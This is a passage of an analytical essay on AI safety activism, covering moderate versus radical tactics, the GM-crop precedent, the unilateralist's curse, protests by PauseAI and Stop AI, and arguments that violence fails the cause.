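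Insiders' warnings probably mattered because, as the experiments on tolerance suggest, an Anthropic researcher is harder to dismiss as a crank than an activist is. But Leike and Sharma were also insiders, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Part of the difference may be luck. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. A post can start one because an influential account happened to share it early. Cascades can spread false warnings as easily as true ones, so Coxon's 100 million views aren't evidence that he was right.

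Radicals can claim some indirect credit. Yudkowsky's writing helped start the field in which many of these insiders work, though that was an effect of his arguments, not of his demand for airstrikes. MIRI also had a draft treaty ready when politicians began to look for one. This may matter more, because politicians in a crisis often turn to proposals that already exist. If Congress ever takes up MIRI's draft after an accident, preparing it early will have been worthwhile, even though it looked absurd for years.

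### Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops

Hard opposition to a new technology has won strict rules at least once. In the 1980s most Europeans had barely heard of genetically modified (GM) crops, and Europe had essentially no rules on them until 1990. By the end of the 1990s the European Union had stopped approving new ones. The freeze lasted until 2004, and in 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

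The opposition was often confrontational. Activists dressed as superheroes to occupy offices of the seed company Monsanto, and stripped at the World Food Summit. In 1999 Greenpeace members tore up a trial field of GM maize in England, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. Most of these protests involved few people but drew wide coverage. Monsanto lost despite the industry's wealth. In 1998 the company spent about $5 million on a single European advertising campaign.

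Between 1996 and 1999, public opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Several events unrelated to the safety of GM maize had made people nervous about food and genetics. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep.

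Activists also had allies who could act. Green parties sat in several governments, and each country could set some of its own rules. In June 1999 five countries said they would block new GM approvals, which was enough to stop them across the EU. Supermarkets wanted to avoid trouble with customers, and the big British chains had begun removing GM ingredients in 1998.

American activists made similar demands, and some used even harsher tactics, but they failed. On the last day of 1999, the Earth Liberation Front set fire to offices at Michigan State University over research on GM crops, and the United States kept planting more GM crops. This suggests that Europe's result owed a lot to its food scares, political system and retailers.

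An AI halt would be harder to win in most of these respects. GM food offered shoppers almost nothing they wanted, while many people use AI every day. Europe could also keep GM crops out of its own fields without American or Chinese help, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to hold everywhere. So the GM case is a better precedent for national limits on AI than for a worldwide shutdown. But it shows that an industry with money and government support can lose to a fairly small movement when the public is already uneasy for other reasons.

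### Should advocates say what they really think?

Another argument for extreme demands is that some advocates sincerely believe in them, and hiding this has drawbacks. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares urges people, including those who work in AI policy, to say what they believe about AI "loudly and often". He thinks listeners pick up on an advocate's embarrassment about mentioning extinction and learn to treat the subject as shameful, and that they are more likely to respond seriously if the advocate presents it as a serious and sensible concern.

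Soares suspects that many advocates mistake their own discomfort for evidence of how their audience will react. They feel awkward telling a congressional aide that AI might kill everyone, so they assume the aide would react badly and never find out whether that's true.

Advocates who hide their real concerns can also lose trust. Suppose an advocate who is worried about superintelligence lobbies a legislative aide for a testing law by talking only about fake videos. If the aide later reads her private posts, he may doubt everything else she told him. Even if he never finds out, he may write a law about fake videos that does nothing to slow a dangerous training run. She would then have to start again, and she may not have time if she is right about the danger.

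But candor doesn't require certainty or an extreme demand. An advocate who thinks the risk is 15%, favors mandatory testing, and says so is as candid as Yudkowsky. One reply to Soares was that it's a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious. Confidence may help an advocate get a hearing, but she still has to argue for her view.

The best argument for working as a moderate is that it helps people learn, rather than that it makes them respectable. In *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris says he spends most of his time on safety measures that AI companies might adopt even if they were willing to spend little. His audience is company staff who know the systems well and will notice his mistakes. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less, give the subject only brief attention and need to be persuaded to take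 an interest. Shlegeris thinks this makes radicals' thinking sloppier over time, and they end up repeating slogans. He adds that this isn't a strong reason to believe the moderates are right, and he considers radical activism very promising.

There are two good objections to Shlegeris's point. First, company staff are well informed but can be the wrong audience, because they are paid to build the systems and have reasons not to conclude that they should stop. Second, some activists do pay attention to detail. A former machine learning engineer who volunteers for PauseAI pointed to a campaign about specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken. But he admitted that he found it hard to have real conversations with people inside the companies, which supports part of Shlegeris's point.

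Moderates can also show results. SB 53 is law, and a company that adopts a cheap monitoring system is safer right away, whatever happens to the treaty. This doesn't settle whether radicals should stop asking for more. The two groups can do different jobs, as long as the radicals' demands don't make company staff or legislators unwilling to talk to the moderates.

### Weak rules in place of adequate ones

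Radicals worry that moderates' successes could make a halt less likely. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* describes how opponents of a serious restriction could use this effect deliberately, by promoting a milder proposal that makes the serious one look radical. An AI company might back a law on publishing safety plans partly to make mandatory limits on training seem excessive.

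The survey experiments don't support that version very well. In them, a policy looked more centrist when respondents also saw a more extreme one. A mild new proposal falls between the halt and the status quo, so it doesn't change the ends of the scale and shouldn't make the halt look more extreme.

Ordinary politics gives a stronger reason to worry, because legislators who have passed an AI law can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem. The industry's super PACs want a weak national standard, which would go further by overriding stronger state laws that already exist. The 1963 nuclear test ban may have weakened pressure for further limits by removing the public's main reason for alarm. But Europe's modest 1990 rules on GM crops didn't prevent much stricter ones a decade later, and they gave campaigners a process they could block.

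Whether a weak law is worth having depends on how much it helps by itself and how far it delays something better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% with no rules, 18% with weak rules and 5% with adequate ones, and that adequate rules have a 20% chance of passing if nobody passes weak ones first. The overall risk without the weak law is

(0.20 × 5%) + (0.80 × 20%) = 17%.

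If the weak law passes and halves the chance of adequate rules to 10%, the risk is

(0.10 × 5%) + (0.90 × 18%) = 16.7%,

so the law is still slightly worth having. It does harm only if it pushes the chance of adequate rules below about 8%. But if the weak rules barely work and reduce the risk only to 19.5%, they do harm as soon as that chance falls below about 17%. Moderates who expect testing and disclosure to prevent some disasters can therefore accept a good deal of displacement, while someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that only a halt will work can accept almost none.

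## How one group's choice of tactics affects everyone else

A group can block a doorway or start a hunger strike without asking the rest of the AI safety movement, but the consequences affect the whole movement. Even if most advocates think a tactic is a mistake, a single group that disagrees will still go ahead with it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. When anyone in a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

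Suppose ten groups are each considering a tactic that would in fact harm the cause. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be helpful, and they judge independently. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%.

With twenty groups, it would be 88%. None of these groups is reckless, since each would judge correctly nine times out of ten.

Real groups don't judge independently, because they read the same essays and often know each other. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance of the harmful act would be only 10%, as if there were a single group. If they shared one verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 38%. But shared judgment also makes a second opinion less useful. If a group and the nine others it consults have all read the same misleading study, the others will repeat the group's mistake instead of correcting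 it.

Bostrom and his coauthors recommend that people in this position make the act no more likely than it would be if the group decided together. They can talk first, hold a vote, or treat the fact that nobody else has acted as evidence that acting is a bad idea. The main objection is that a majority can also block good acts. Say a different tactic would help the cause, but it looks alarming, so each group has only a 40% chance of recognizing its value. The results for ten independent groups depend on how many have to agree:

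| Rule for going ahead | Harmful tactic goes ahead | Helpful tactic goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group can decide | 65% | 99% |
| At least three groups must agree | 7% | 83% |
| A majority must agree | Less than 0.1% | 17% |

With these invented numbers, a group that acted only if two other groups agreed would avoid most of the harm and keep most of the benefit. Requiring a majority makes more sense for a tactic that could set the movement back for years.

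Insulate Britain's road blockades may have been a useful tactic that a majority would have rejected. Transformer reports that the blockades were unpopular, but that Social Change Lab credits them with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. The blockades also helped bring about Britain's harsher protest laws, which apply to campaigners for every cause.

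Consulting other groups also carries a risk. If PauseAI discussed every blockade with Stop AI beforehand, it could no longer say it had nothing to do with the blockades. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab has suggested that groups concerned about AI might find a common aim if they met regularly. Agreeing on an aim is less risky than planning tactics together, but it wouldn't stop a group that shares the aim from misjudging a tactic.

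### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman reports that PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter inspired the group's name. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a separate organization, and says it vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message so that people don't associate it with extreme views.

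Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI before they pushed for civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which describes itself as nonviolent and wants a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence, according to KALW (2025). In February 2025, its members chained shut the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters. That November, someone from the group's defense team served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theater. In December, police jailed Reichstadter for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI, KQED reported.

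Moderate and disruptive tactics suit different targets. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that AI safety must avoid the party divide over climate "at all costs", which is a reason to choose tactics that legislators in both parties can tolerate. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025, had attended a small, brief PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. He thought activists put pressure on a company by coming back every day and "actually being annoying".

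Joint protests make the groups harder to tell apart. In March 2026 Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI in what he called the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Stop AI and Reichstadter also took part, according to Futurism. Moderates are more likely to benefit from a radical wing if the public can see that the two are separate.

### The lockdown at OpenAI

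On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the company's offices to "murder people". Before that, he had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader, Matthew Hall, during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI said it had expelled him and alerted the police. No attack followed. Goldman reported that Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, so no court has tested the allegations.

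Both Stop AI and PauseAI had to issue statements condemning violence. Within days, Transformer was asking about the pitfalls of building an activist movement around AI safety at all. Reporters brought up the lockdown again five months later, when they looked into both groups after the attack on Altman's home. PauseAI was still answering questions about Kirchner, whom it had expelled before Stop AI existed.

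### The blockade and hunger strike at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, in the largest public offering ever. More than 100 people rallied outside its headquarters that day, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Some called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs and trains a successor that is better at building AI than it is.

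Around noon, dozens of protesters sat or stood in the doorway of Anthropic's headquarters. Private security couldn't persuade them to leave, and police made arrests at about 2:30 p.m., according to The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Pho saw at least four people in handcuffs, including Reichstadter, and a police lieutenant said each would get a ticket and a court date.

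The crowd also included much more conventional figures. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew a lot of attention in September, was there, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, gave a speech. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, called for governments to step in, while a woman blocking the entrance called the building a crime scene. Speakers like Krueger and Ladish can make a blockade look more respectable, but they also become easier to associate with whatever the blockaders do next.

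In New York, police arrested at least four people who tried to block the door of the Nasdaq building that day. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) shows that this was a different campaign. Stop Funding Billionaires was worried that pension funds would lose money when an AI bubble burst, and protesters also objected to the military's use of Anthropic's models. But many people would have seen only that police had arrested anti-AI protesters on both coasts. AI safety groups can therefore gain or lose from the choices of groups that don't share their main concern, so the people who can affect the movement by acting alone far outnumber its members.

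On November 23, Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates from a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic could meet two of the eight conditions for ending the strike without anyone else acting. It could put the heading "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, with an explanation underneath, or halt all its AI research and development and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Governments could meet another two, by ratifying a treaty to halt AI development or by using executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement in the United States.

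The last four don't require concessions from anyone. TechSpot lists them as a better use of Callender's time, a credible new framework for how agents make decisions, a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours, and a decline in health past limits set in advance. The health limit is important for Callender's own sake, and it also protects the cause, because a death would lead many people to see the movement as deadly to its members.

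A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four-day fast, and several others sat with Callender around a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Davis (2026) reported in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that Anthropic didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. Pho reported that the strike was in its tenth day on December 2.

Callender hopes to pressure Anthropic through publicity, and has said that a fast of 40 days or more would be bad press for the company (Ferreira (2026), *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). There is little sign so far that this works. Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days in 2025, and the company kept building stronger models. Anthropic announced its training delay on the eighth day of Callender's strike, but the delay met none of the eight conditions.

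A hunger strike is also a fairly mild case of the unilateralist's curse, because most of the physical risk falls on the person who chose it. In a blockade, more of the harm falls on other people, including advocates who may find it harder to get meetings with officials. Activists have more reason to consult other people first when those people would bear a larger share of the harm.

### What groups do to prevent violence

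PauseAI and Stop AI both require nonviolence. A pledge of nonviolence can affect how people behave at a protest. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, civil rights volunteers signed a card promising nonviolence and went through training before they marched. They mostly kept their promise, while some bystanders, who had made no such promise, threw rocks and bottles at the police.

Forum rules have a similar limit. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had joined Stop AI's public forum months earlier and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he was firmly told yes and then stopped using the forum. If the charges are true, the rule kept violent talk off the forum but didn't change his mind, and because it led him to stop posting, the group had no further chance to notice that something was wrong.

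Moderators also have very little evidence to judge by. On PauseAI's server, one post linked to the same man read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," which a volunteer could also write about phoning a senator.

Expelling members mainly protects the group that expels them. Elmore removed two men from PauseAI, so PauseAI can truthfully say that it doesn't tolerate lawbreaking. But the two men then founded Stop AI, where PauseAI couldn't overrule them, which added one more group able to act alone. Stop AI says it removed both of them in 2025, yet a year later Reichstadter was blocking Anthropic's doors at a protest where Stop AI members were holding signs. Keeping the two men in PauseAI might have restrained them, or it might have made PauseAI responsible for what they did.

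The November 2025 lockdown is the best evidence that any safeguard works. People alarmed by what Kirchner had reportedly said told the police, and OpenAI was able to protect its staff before anyone arrived. Nobody knows whether an attack would have followed, but the warning would have been valuable if one had.

Public condemnation is the easiest safeguard, and outsiders have good reason to discount it. Yudkowsky points out that if condemning an attack were enough to escape blame, a leader could send out assassins and then publicly disown them. A group is more convincing when it does something that risks harming itself, such as reporting one of its own members or preserving messages that could embarrass it.

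After the April attack, Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, said it wasn't appropriate to blame the AI safety community. But Covarrubias also said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so preventing radicalization "needs to be an active, ongoing effort" (*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). Nobody seems to have published results from a program to prevent radicalization in AI safety.

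Experts who study anti-AI groups also disagree about what such a program should change. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and longtime critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. If she is right, better moderation wouldn't address the main cause. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks ignoring people's concerns feeds resentment, and that it's wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. Groups could address both concerns by continuing to describe the danger and saying more about what people can lawfully do about it.

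Attacks are so rare that it will be hard to find out whether any of these safeguards reduce violence. Suppose there would be an average of two attacks a year without safeguards and one with them. There would then be no attacks in about 14% of years without safeguards and about 37% of years with them, so a single year with or without an attack would be weak evidence about whether the safeguards worked. Groups have to adopt them on common sense, which is reason enough when they take only a few hours of a moderator's time.

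### Yudkowsky's argument that only law can work

A pledge works better if people understand the reason for it. Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* on the forum LessWrong on April 13, 2026, three days after the attack on Altman's home. He argues that someone who fully accepts that superintelligence would kill everyone still has no strategic reason for violence:

1. A ban on superintelligence has to hold everywhere.
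2. No single executive, researcher or company is essential to building it.
3. Partial success brings almost no benefit, unlike in climate activism, where preventing one coal plant makes the world slightly cooler.
4. Violence costs a movement the sympathy of the public and politicians, whose support it needs for a ban.
5. Only governments can apply rules everywhere and reliably, so advocates need law, and violence makes that law harder to get.

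Desperation doesn't change any of these steps. Yudkowsky compares it to having a child with cancer, where no degree of certainty about the diagnosis would make a cruel act cure the child. He also tells readers to notice who is urging them on. Some supporters of faster AI development taunt safety advocates for not being violent, and he reasons that they would be afraid to if they thought violence would help the advocates. This is evidence only of what the taunters believe, and a commenter pointed out that one of the posts he quoted was a joke making the same point as his. But the White House adviser did blame "doomers" after the attack, which supports Yudkowsky's view that opponents can benefit from violence.

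One commenter reasonably objected to the third premise, arguing that if Google's AI lab closed, the world might gain months to pass laws or make progress on safety, and that local restrictions can spread elsewhere. This is a good argument for local laws, which Yudkowsky may undervalue, but it doesn't justify violence. Another commenter explained that some local efforts help build the coalition needed for a global agreement, while political violence makes that coalition harder to build.

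The fourth premise is the most disputed. Yudkowsky says statistics show that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with functioning police. Critics replied that violent movements that win tend to hide or justify what they did, that researchers may be reluctant to publish evidence in favor of violence, and that the American revolutionaries took up arms and won. Others answered that old revolutions don't fit his qualification about functioning police, and that an attack on an executive's home is much more like a protest than an uprising.

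A commenter who had reviewed the research was 80% confident that violent protest doesn't work, 90% confident that peaceful protest does, and only 40% confident that violence backfires. The commenter also said no good study compares a movement that mixes the two with one that is entirely peaceful. This fits the experiments that Orazani and colleagues pooled. So the general research supports the claim that violence fails better than the claim that it backfires. For AI, the case that violence backfires rests more on how easily opponents used one attack against people who had nothing to do with it.

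Another commenter objected that violence could work indirectly, by drawing attention or by frightening people into changing their behavior. But advocates can get attention without violence, as Coxon's resignation post showed. Fear is more likely to lead governments to protect AI companies than to restrict them. Police were already watching lawful critics of data centers before the attack on Altman.

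Other critics questioned whether governments use force predictably. A Russian reader said that some states write laws that everyone breaks, so that officials can punish anyone they like. An AI treaty would have to bind these governments too, which makes it harder to trust, but this doesn't make private violence any more likely to bring about a treaty.

The strongest objection is that law may not come in time. One commenter noted that countries agreed to limit nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima had demonstrated the danger and the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. Governments still seem to think they can win the AI race, and they may not act until after a disaster, which could be too late. The commenter advised having legislation ready for when governments become willing to act. Yudkowsky is right that the nuclear agreements prove countries can restrain a technology without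 a world tyranny, but they don't show that countries will do it before something terrible happens. Even if he is wrong to hope for a law in time, violence is no substitute because, as another reader put it, a private group would find it far harder to defeat the American and Chinese militaries than to win a fight in a legislature.

Yudkowsky's way of arguing against violence could also hurt the cause. Someone who hears a long explanation of why violence wouldn't work may wonder whether the speaker would support it if it did. One commenter thought this made ordinary listeners uneasy because they expect to hear simply that violence is wrong. Yudkowsky chose the practical argument because it should also persuade people unmoved by moral ones. That makes sense on a forum where a frightened reader might be considering violence, but a group speaking to the public should first say that violence is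 wrong.
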